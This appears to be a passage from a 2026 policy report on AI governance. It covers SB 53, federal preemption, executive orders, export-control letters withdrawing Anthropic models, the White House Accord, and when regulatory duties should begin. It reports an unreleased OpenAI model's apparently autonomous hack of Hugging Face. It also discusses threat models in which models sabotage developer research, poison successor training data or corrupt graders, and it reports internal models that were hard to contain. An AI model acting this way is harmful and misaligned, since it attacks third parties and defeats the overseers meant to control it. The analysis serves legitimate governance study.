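OpenAI's proposal would do little more than close the gap that the hack exposed. It would cover a model that breaks into another company, but a model that sabotages its own developer's research, or a thief who steals the weights, could still fall outside the reporting rules. The timing also made quick action harder, because the governor's deadline for signing the year's bills was September 30 (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, still listed better reporting of serious incidents and preparation for AI that fully automates AI research among the improvements California needs to make.

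In a separate dispute over release, a watchdog group called the Midas Project argued in September that OpenAI may have broken SB 53 when it released its Astra models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. If that commitment was part of OpenAI's framework, SB 53 penalizes failing to keep it. The group could spot the alleged omission because the assessments should have been public, but it could not have spotted one in a confidential summary about a withheld model.

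California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and then subpoenaed the company for details about the security of its models and the risks they pose, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued OpenAI on November 16. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports his claim that a lack of safeguards led to the hacking of Hugging Face, and Holtzclaw's *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) also describes a complaint about inadequate safeguards.

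SB 53 is an awkward basis for that complaint because it does not require safeguards to be adequate. To win under it, the state would need to show that OpenAI broke its own framework, made a misleading statement or failed to file something. But SB 53 explicitly preserves duties and remedies under other laws, so a developer can face a lawsuit over an unreleased model even when it had nothing to report.

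### Federal attempts to override the state laws

Congress could make both state laws unenforceable by passing a federal law that preempts (overrides) them. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed such a law, but members of both chambers had drafted one.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the preempted laws as those related to AI development.

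That wording would matter a great deal for the duties in this section. A state could argue that its transparency reports regulate deployment and should survive. It would have a harder time defending rules triggered by the start of training, and New York's requirement to register before developing a model looks especially vulnerable. Internal use would be difficult to classify, since a model that helps build its successor is both in use and part of development.

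A Senate draft reported in September would give more in return for overriding state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, a power neither state has. But if that power applied only to releases, withheld models could have less oversight than they do now, because the states' internal-use summaries might disappear with nothing to replace them. Everett and Gold reported that bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by the end of September.

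## US federal measures: from reports on training to government access before release

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, so presidents have relied on executive orders and older laws on defense production and exports. The Biden administration required companies to report their training plans. The Trump administration has focused on the weeks before release, mostly through formally voluntary arrangements.

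| Measure | Legal basis | Binding on companies? | Trigger | Reaches a withheld model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Defense Production Act | Yes, until January 2025 | Planning or carrying out a large training run | Yes |
| AI diffusion rule, January 2025 | Export-control law | Withdrawn in May 2025 | Sending closed weights abroad | Only if the weights leave the country |
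| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | General presidential authority | No | Planned release to trusted partners | Only if the developer volunteers |
| Commerce Department letter, June 12, 2026 | Export-control law, disputed | Yes, until June 30 | Export, or access by a foreign national | Yes, for foreign staff |
| Request about GPT-5.6, June 2026 | None cited | No | Planned public launch | No |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | None | No | Agreed calendar dates | Possibly |

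### Executive Order 14110 and reports on planned training

Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or had shown they intended to (Federal Register, 2023). These were broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that could easily be modified to do so. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data.

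Companies had to report, on an ongoing basis:

- their planned and current training, and how they protected it against intruders and hackers;
- who owned and held the weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to make the model safer.

Until the government's standards agency, NIST, issued guidance on testing, companies had to report any tests of their models related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not require them to run these tests, so a company that tested less had less to report, as with SB 53's summaries.

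None of these duties depended on release, so a company that trained a model above the threshold and never released it owed the same reports as one that sold its model to the public. The information about weights might have been more valuable for an unreleased model, since the government had few other ways to learn that the model existed. For open-weight models, the order directed the department only to consult the public and report to the president on risks, benefits and possible policies.

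The order also required anyone who acquired, built or possessed a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second to report its location and total computing power. The government could therefore learn about a potential developer before that developer had planned a training run. The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers that trained large models. SB 1047's customer checks had a similar purpose but covered American customers too.

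### The proposed quarterly reports

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent companies a first mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. In September, BIS proposed in the Federal Register to make the reports quarterly (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024).

Each quarter, a company would have had to tell BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. A company with nothing more to report would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

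The notice could have come much earlier than under the EU AI Act. If a company had decided in early April to start a large run on September 1, its April 15 notice would have had to include the run, four and a half months before training began. But the quarterly schedule could also have delayed the notice. If the company had fixed its plan on April 20 and started training on June 1, its first notice would not have been due until July 15, compared with May 4 under the EU's two-week limit.

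The proposal also counted compute per training run, whereas the EU counts all the compute that contributes to a model. A company that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning could have argued that these were two runs, each below the threshold. BIS's definition of training included both stages, but the proposal did not specify when one run ended and another began.

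The rule had no revenue test and would have applied to nonprofits and universities as well as companies, and to the foreign branches of American organizations. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds at the time, and that the new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. The government would have kept the answers confidential, so the public would have learned little about withheld models.

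Both the survey and the proposed rule relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president find out whether American industry can support the national defense. BIS argued that makers of military equipment, intelligence systems and cybersecurity software increasingly depend on AI. It said the government therefore needed to know who was developing the most capable models, whether the models were reliable, and whether an adversary could steal or misuse them.

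The Act provided a fairly strong basis for collecting information, even if a company might have objected that a test for self-replication has little to do with industrial capacity. Its definition of national defense includes homeland security, and it gives the president broad powers to demand reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. The proposal gave BIS no power to stop a training run or delay a release, and it set no safety standard for models to meet.

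BIS never finished the rule. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, along with many of Biden's other orders (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order similar reports without new legislation, as long as Congress keeps the Act's information powers in force.

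### Export controls and the exception for published weights

Export controls can apply at any stage of a model's development or release, because they depend on who receives an item and where. In the last days of Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule, which mainly limited exports of advanced chips but also covered model weights. The rule exempted published weights, but a developer would generally have needed a license to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

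The exemption follows a general principle of American export law. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, do not apply to software that is already widely available. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces this principle partly to the First Amendment's protection of access to information.

Publishing a model's weights therefore removed the license requirement. A laboratory might have needed a license to copy an unpublished model to its own servers abroad, even if only its own staff would use it there, but it could have posted the same weights publicly without a license.

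Probably few developers would have published a model just to avoid applying for a license, because they would have given away something very expensive to train. The more serious problem was that the rule did not cover publishing a model's weights, the one kind of transfer that nobody can reverse. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help with open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints.

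The rule also did not apply to a model that stayed on servers in the United States. Its threshold was based on training compute, but training a model did not by itself require a license.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing it. The Commerce Department said that the rule "stifled American innovation". A replacement was promised, but its approach and timing were still unclear, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The withdrawal left the export-control list without the planned entry for model weights, and this gap became important a year later.

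### The June 2026 order on access before release

After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities in April 2026, the administration became much more interested in seeing models early. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

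- Developers could ask the government whether a model under development was a "covered frontier model".
- They could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they planned to release it to "other trusted partners".
- They could work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30-day period ends at the first limited release, which may be well before the public gets access. If the framework had existed for Mythos Preview, which went to partners on April 7, the government could have started testing around March 8. By then Anthropic's staff had already been using the model for 12 days.

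The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their cyber abilities rather than on training compute. This answers Governor Newsom's objection to compute thresholds, but models cannot be assessed before they are trained. The tests also leave out a model that could help build a biological weapon but is poor at hacking.

The order cites only the president's general authority under the Constitution and the laws of the United States. It instructs agencies and imposes no obligations on companies. Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance for developing or releasing AI models. Even so, Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes the order as the administration's most significant step toward federal oversight of AI.

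The 30-day period never begins for a withheld model, because the developer has no planned release to count back from. The developer may ask for an assessment during development, but if it says nothing, the order gives the government no way to find out about the model. Under Executive Order 14110, the government would have learned of the model from the developer's reports at the planning stage.

The Congressional Research Service warned in July, before the agencies had finished the framework, that there could be gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short. It added that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. The agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s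 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### How the government made Anthropic withdraw two models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration used binding powers. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) quotes an official saying that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter.

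The letter required Anthropic to obtain a license before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever located, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The license had to be "individually-validated", so Anthropic had to apply for it and could not rely on a general permission. Axios reported that the company would face financial and civil penalties if it did not comply.

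Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied. It presumably could not check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users.

Anthropic and the official quoted by Axios gave different accounts of the government's reasons. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It examined a demonstration and found that the technique had identified a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The official gave the broader reason that the models should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses. By that reasoning, even excellent safeguards might not have been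 enough.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which BIS uses to tell a particular company that it needs a license. It cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, and a statutory provision on interim controls for emerging technology. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the regulation is an odd choice for a restriction that applies to foreigners of every nationality.

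A larger problem was that people who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's servers never receive its weights. Under the regulations, giving technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States can be a "deemed export" to that person's country, but only if the company releases it. BIS had explained that potential access to technology is not a release, and had treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

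The government's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory with access could distill Fable 5, training its own model on Fable 5's answers to gain some of its abilities. The essay compares this to reverse engineering finished software. The regulations exclude such software from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, convert it back into something like its source code. The analogy is good, though distillation at scale may be easier than reverse engineering, and the law was not written with distillation in mind.

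Under another theory, which the essay attributes to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, a model's individual answers could be controlled technology if they contain information needed to make a controlled item. Detailed instructions for building a weapon could qualify. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

Gizmodo's *Feds’ legal basis for ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models* also quotes Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, who thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all. Members of the House asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process for emerging technologies, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, but the department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts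 may never settle these questions.

The legal argument for the letter is stronger inside the laboratory. An employee who works directly with the weights has access to the technology itself, so giving a foreign employee that access is probably a release. Staff who only send requests to an internal tool are in much the same position as customers. Because a deemed export does not require an earlier sale or launch, export controls could restrict some of the work on a model that the company never offers to anyone.

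Even so, this would be a strange way to regulate internal use, because it depends on the nationality of the staff rather than on what the model does. If the department sent a similar letter about a withheld model, American employees could still use it to write code or train its successor, however dangerous it was. The department would also have to know about the model before it could send a letter.

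### How the models came back

On June 26 the department exempted a list of approved organizations from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes Lutnick's finding that appropriate safeguards were in place for certain trusted partners. The exemption also covered those partners' foreign employees, which made it possible for an ordinary company to use the model.

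Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that, according to the letter, Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. The letter contained no details of what this involved. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic announced on June 30 that the department had lifted the controls on both models and said it would start restoring access the next day.

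Anthropic had complied while objecting to the process. Its statement supported a government power to block unsafe deployments, if a statute granted that power and the process was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Rozenshtein called the directive a "standardless export letter" based on contested facts, and contrasted it with the third-party assessments and protections against arbitrary decisions that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for.

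### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 for everyone on June 26. Instead, at the government's request, it gave a preview to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. No public account cites a legal authority for the request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, quotes OpenAI's explanation and argues that its cooperation was voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic after Anthropic declined a similar request. In Conner's view, the unpublished framework, the export controls and the request together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one.

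This reasonably describes what happened with releases in June. One company refused to wait and lost its product for more than two weeks, and another agreed to wait until the government approved. But under a normal licensing system, applicants know what they must show and can usually appeal. Conner worries that a president could use the secrecy to favor political allies or companies in which his family has invested. He gives no example involving a model release, but companies and the public would have trouble detecting such favoritism.

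Conner wants Congress to give the executive branch a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. He cites two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these issues.

The licensing comparison does not apply to training or internal use. The request OpenAI described concerned the launch and did not require the company to stop its staff from using GPT-5.6. A company willing to forgo sales can train a stronger model and use it internally without federal approval. If the government makes releases slow and unpredictable, it may encourage companies to do this, though commercial pressure to release remains strong.

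### The September Accord and its deadlines

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of major AI companies signed a set of voluntary safety commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that Trump also ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The Accord therefore also covers systems that are not far beyond human ability, despite its name.

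Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Gold (2026) reported in mid-October that the task force had formally adopted its charter (*White House's AI task force gets to work*).

On December 3 the task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX and agreed on the first deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that board reviews are also due in January.

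No statute backs these commitments, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the Accord as nonbinding. A company that misses a deadline breaks a promise to the White House without breaking the law. After June, a company might still worry about how the administration would respond.

State law could make some of the promises enforceable. If a large developer writes the outside audit into the safety framework that SB 53 requires, California can seek a fine if the company fails to carry it out. This would not work if Congress preempted the state law.

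The Accord could cover withheld models better than the June order does, because its deadlines do not depend on a release. Safety teams, internal controls and boards oversee a company's operations, and much of a frontier developer's work involves models that nobody outside the company can use. But hiring an auditor by December 31 guarantees little by itself, because an auditor who sees only the models already on sale would learn nothing about a stronger one that the company's engineers use every day. The January standards therefore need to give auditors access to internal models and to records of how staff use them.

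## Whether duties should begin at training or at release

When a duty should begin depends mainly on whether a model can do serious harm before release. A duty that begins at release comes early enough if the model can do such harm only once outsiders use it, but too late if it can do harm from the company's own servers.

### Harm before outsiders have access

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues for early duties. METR accepts that testing before sale works well for most products, but argues that a company can endanger the public just by possessing a powerful model or using it internally. Thieves could steal the weights, employees could misuse the model, or the model could pursue unintended goals, perhaps even during training.

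The risk of theft is the best argument for duties at the training stage. A company can end the danger from internal use or a public interface by shutting either one down, but once it has trained a model, somebody can steal the weights even if nobody ever runs the model again. METR therefore wants companies to secure their weights before they develop anything more powerful.

Delaney and colleagues think stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing the weights of a publicly deployed one, and possibly harder. That is plausible, but it doesn't justify waiting until release to impose duties, because the company needs good security from the first snapshot worth stealing.

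The case for duties before internal use depends more on what the model is allowed to access. Delaney and colleagues describe how a malicious employee or a misbehaving model could poison the next model's training data, or corrupt the code and automated graders used to train it. The damage could compound and be hard to detect. Charnock and colleagues cite *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025), which raises similar worries that models could exploit their access to weights and training pipelines, and that a few insiders could use very capable systems with no outside oversight.

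Some of this has already happened. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) treats the Hugging Face breach as evidence that some of the riskiest behavior can emerge during testing before release. OpenAI's models were still being tested, so even a duty to assess a model before staff use it for real work might have applied too late. There is much less public evidence for sabotage of a successor model, and that risk remains mostly a well-argued possibility.

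### Models that help build the next model

If a company uses a model to develop its successor, an assessment at release comes after the model has influenced what the company builds next. Kwon and Casper describe internal use as upstream of release for this reason.

The best evidence that such use matters comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on unusually deep access to Anthropic's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central finding was that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase.

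Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. The company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

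Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is more skeptical about what the models can do alone. He finds that benchmark trends suggest models can finish, at an 80% success rate, tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI reports from its own work and 41 times as long as Google does. This gap is a good reason to distrust forecasts of fully automated research, but it doesn't contradict the finding about speed, because models that can handle only short tasks may still save researchers a lot of time.

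A release trigger also misses more the further internal models are ahead of public ones. METR estimates this lead at about two months, which is between the known periods of internal use for Claude Mythos Preview (six weeks) and GPT-4 (six months). For GPT-5, Delaney and colleagues found only that outside testers had access for three weeks before release, and OpenAI's staff may have had the model for longer. These periods measure how long one model stayed internal, which is not quite the same as the gap between a company's best internal and best public models.

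A lead of a given length also matters more when progress speeds up. At twice the earlier pace, a two-month lead represents as much progress as a four-month lead did before. Unreleased models can also change estimates of the pace. According to Mowshowitz, adding Anthropic's recent internal models to the data raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued as before.

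### Weights that nobody can recall

Nobody can recall published weights. Advocates of early duties often cite this fact, but it supports a duty before publication and not necessarily one before training, because a developer can still decide not to publish the weights as long as they stay on its servers.

The law needs to leave enough time between the trigger and the upload. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares five releases and finds that the time between announcing a model and publishing its weights varied widely. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 after 264 days. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published Kimi K3 eleven days after announcing it in July 2026, and other developers published on the day of the announcement. A duty that started with the announcement could therefore give a regulator about nine months or no time.

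Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own servers for those eleven days. Under a law with one trigger for all kinds of release, Moonshot would have had to meet its duties by the first day of that service. It could then have published the model, which can't be undone, without another check. A second duty just before publication would make sense. Not everyone can run Kimi K3 as soon as it is published, since Moonshot recommends using at least 64 AI chips. But the need for that hardware is a weak safeguard against a government or a well-funded criminal group, and developers can also publish smaller distilled versions, as DeepSeek did with its R1 model.

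### The case for waiting

A company can't test a model before training it, so requiring proof beforehand that the model will be safe would require something close to guesswork. SB 1047's drafters ran into this problem and removed the requirement. METR wants companies to forecast abilities better and to avoid training models that their safeguards can't handle, but its more modest minimum is testing for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. The objection is decisive against safety certificates before training, but it has little force against duties to secure the weights, name someone responsible or be able to stop the run, because a company can do all of these without knowing what the model will be able to do.

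Training compute is a poor measure of a model's danger, as Governor Newsom argued when he vetoed SB 1047. If a compute threshold wrongly covers a harmless model, the damage depends on the duty it triggers. A one-page notice wastes an afternoon, while a ban could waste a very expensive research project. Missing a small but dangerous model is harder to excuse, because no early duty would apply to it. A release trigger would do better only if the law required every model to be tested at release, regardless of size.

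Early duties may also burden research that never reaches anyone. Kwon and Casper accept that a badly drawn line between research and operational use could discourage useful experiments. Charnock and colleagues add that the most informative tests of a model's research ability need a lot of computing power and are hard to run reliably, though companies already run such tests for their major releases.

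Legal duties are easier to justify if they increase as the company does more with a model. A model in storage needs little beyond protection against theft, and its developer could end even that duty by deleting the weights. If staff use the model, the developer also needs to test and monitor it. Sixteen major AI companies accepted a version of this approach at the 2024 Seoul summit. Delaney and colleagues note that the companies promised to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training".

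The best practical argument for starting duties at release is probably that if governments also had to examine every internal version of a model, they might examine all of them badly. Regulators have trouble seeing inside a company, and they may lack people who could interpret what they saw. Axios reports that fast development and rising computing costs are already straining the researchers who test frontier models. But waiting until release leaves testers less time with each model, and they never test the models a company withholds.

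Reporting also has drawbacks. A report can reveal a new training run long before release, and Charnock and colleagues worry that news of a company moving its computing power to internal research could push competitors to do the same. METR concedes that keeping a model's existence secret gives it some protection. Confidential reports to a regulator, followed later by a short public version, would address most of these problems.

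Testing at release also works less well than the case for waiting assumes. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* argues that such testing is deficient enough to justify rules even before development starts. The tests give only limited assurance about abilities nobody thought to look for, and by release the company has usually spent the money and promised the product.

### Three gaps in the existing laws

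Kwon and Casper identify three gaps through which internal use can escape oversight: unclear scope, assessments made at one point in time, and missing information. They find all three in the EU AI Act, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Senate bill. They wrote in January 2026, and their claims can now be tested against later events.

Unclear scope is mainly a problem in the EU, since the undefined word "extensively" in the two state laws affects only one review. Kwon and Casper propose basing duties on what a model does, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive systems. Alternatively, they suggest a limit on the total computation used to run the model internally. A company could measure that fairly easily, but the limit might not track risk, because a model that summarizes meetings all year could exceed it while one that spends a night rewriting security software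 would not.

The second gap they identify concerns gradual change. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further and gives it new tools every day in February. By March it may be a very different system, yet the company may never have had to update its assessment, because no single change looked important. Mythos Preview is a real but milder example, since staff began using it before the final snapshot.

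This gap also exists for public models, since a developer can change a chatbot every week, though customers may notice. The EU's Code of Practice partly closes the gap by requiring companies to update their Model Reports, but the company judges when a change is big enough to need an update. Making companies compare the current model with the last version they assessed would help, because small changes would then be counted together.

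The third gap is the same circular problem as in the Senate bill. A regulator has to know which companies are covered before it can ask them anything. New York's registration duty solves only part of this, because companies don't have to list their models.

Internal use generated several outside signals in 2026, although Kwon and Casper write that it generates none. Hugging Face was a victim of a model that OpenAI had not released, OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts revealed another unreleased model, and Anthropic told investors how much AI was speeding up its research. A regulator can work out from such news which companies to question. These signals are still a poor substitute for reports, because the first came only after the damage and the others came because the companies chose, or needed, to speak.

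Anthropic's statements show how much a summary can leave out. In August it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but gave readers little indication of how close that estimate was to two. State regulators who receive only summaries of internal risk could face the same problem.

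Outside access only partly helped. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate reason and perhaps also a safety one. The redactions mean the public has to trust METR, which saw the evidence only because Anthropic agreed. A regulator with the right to see the unredacted evidence would not need Anthropic's agreement.

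### What each trigger encourages

If duties begin at release, companies have a reason to withhold a model, because internal use then requires much less of them than a public launch. Duties that begin at training instead give companies a reason to train elsewhere, split a training run or stay below the threshold.

| Trigger | Way to avoid the duty | Behavior so far |
|---|---|---|
| Large training run | Move the run, divide it or stay below the threshold | Critics predicted it, but there is no clear public case |
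| Internal use | Describe the work as testing | No clear public case |
| Release | Keep the model internal or release a distilled version | Companies do withhold models, but apparently for other reasons |

There is little evidence so far that these incentives have changed what companies do. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities, and OpenAI said it spent the six months before GPT-4's launch on safety research and testing. Neither case shows a company avoiding a legal duty. Such a motive would be hard to prove because a company rarely has only one reason for delaying a launch.

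People in the field expect companies to withhold more models. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked participants whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and 20% expected public release. This is a small group predicting what others will do. Participants also named pressures against withholding, including the need to earn money, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting about new abilities.

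One participant expected companies to train a large base model, keep it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. The participant cited cost and the risk that competitors would copy the large model. A company could therefore do this for business reasons and reduce its legal duties without trying to, especially in the EU, where the parent model's training need not count toward the distilled model's total.

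Staying below a compute threshold to avoid a training trigger is attractive mainly to companies near the threshold. A developer planning 1.2 × 10^26 operations could avoid a 10^26 threshold by cutting its run by a sixth, but one planning 10^27 would have to cut nine-tenths and would fall well behind its competitors. Dividing a run to stay under the threshold works only if the law counts each run separately, which the EU does not.

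Moving abroad is harder to prevent. A release duty can cover anyone who sells in California or Europe, but a withheld model has no customers, so its developer can move the computers, and eventually the staff, to a place without such rules. Kwon and Casper suggest barring a company from releasing models until it complies with the rules on internal use. This would work well against companies that depend on sales but would hardly affect one that doesn't.

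### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company instead of the model, which would largely avoid the choice between training and release. A large developer would have duties because of the kind of company it is, much as a bank does. Nobody would have to decide when testing became everyday use, because the duties would already apply. The company's security and internal controls would have to cover stored and half-trained models as well as products.

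Parts of the existing laws already impose company-wide duties. SB 53's safety framework covers all of a large developer's frontier models, and the White House Accord asks companies for safety teams and auditors. Company-wide duties are particularly well suited to preventing theft and internal misuse, since a company's guards and access controls usually protect many models at once.

The law still needs a threshold, and each option leaves out some developers. A revenue test misses a well-funded laboratory that has no products to sell. A spending test like the one in the proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would cover that laboratory, but a company might divide its spending among affiliates unless the law adds them together. Either test can miss a small group that starts from downloaded weights, which anyone with enough chips can do with Kimi K3. A test based on size can also burden a large company whose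 models are harmless, unless the law covers only companies working at the frontier.

The larger objection to company-level duties is that some decisions concern a single model. A company with excellent controls can still publish the weights of a model that helps people build biological weapons. Company-level duties could replace a training trigger fairly well, but they could not replace testing a model before publishing its weights.

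### The November 2026 dispute over internal-only models

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

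Keeping a model internal would protect the public from customers who misuse it, and would keep its weights off the internet unless somebody stole them. It would do much less to protect against a model that the company itself struggles to contain. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. METR had made essentially the same argument almost two years earlier.

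OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Delaying a release addresses the danger from customers but leaves open what the company would do with a model that failed the requirements. It could fix the model, delete it, or keep using it to build the next one. A law whose duties begin at release treats these choices the same, although only deletion removes the risk of theft and only the third choice uses a model that failed its safety tests to help design its successor.
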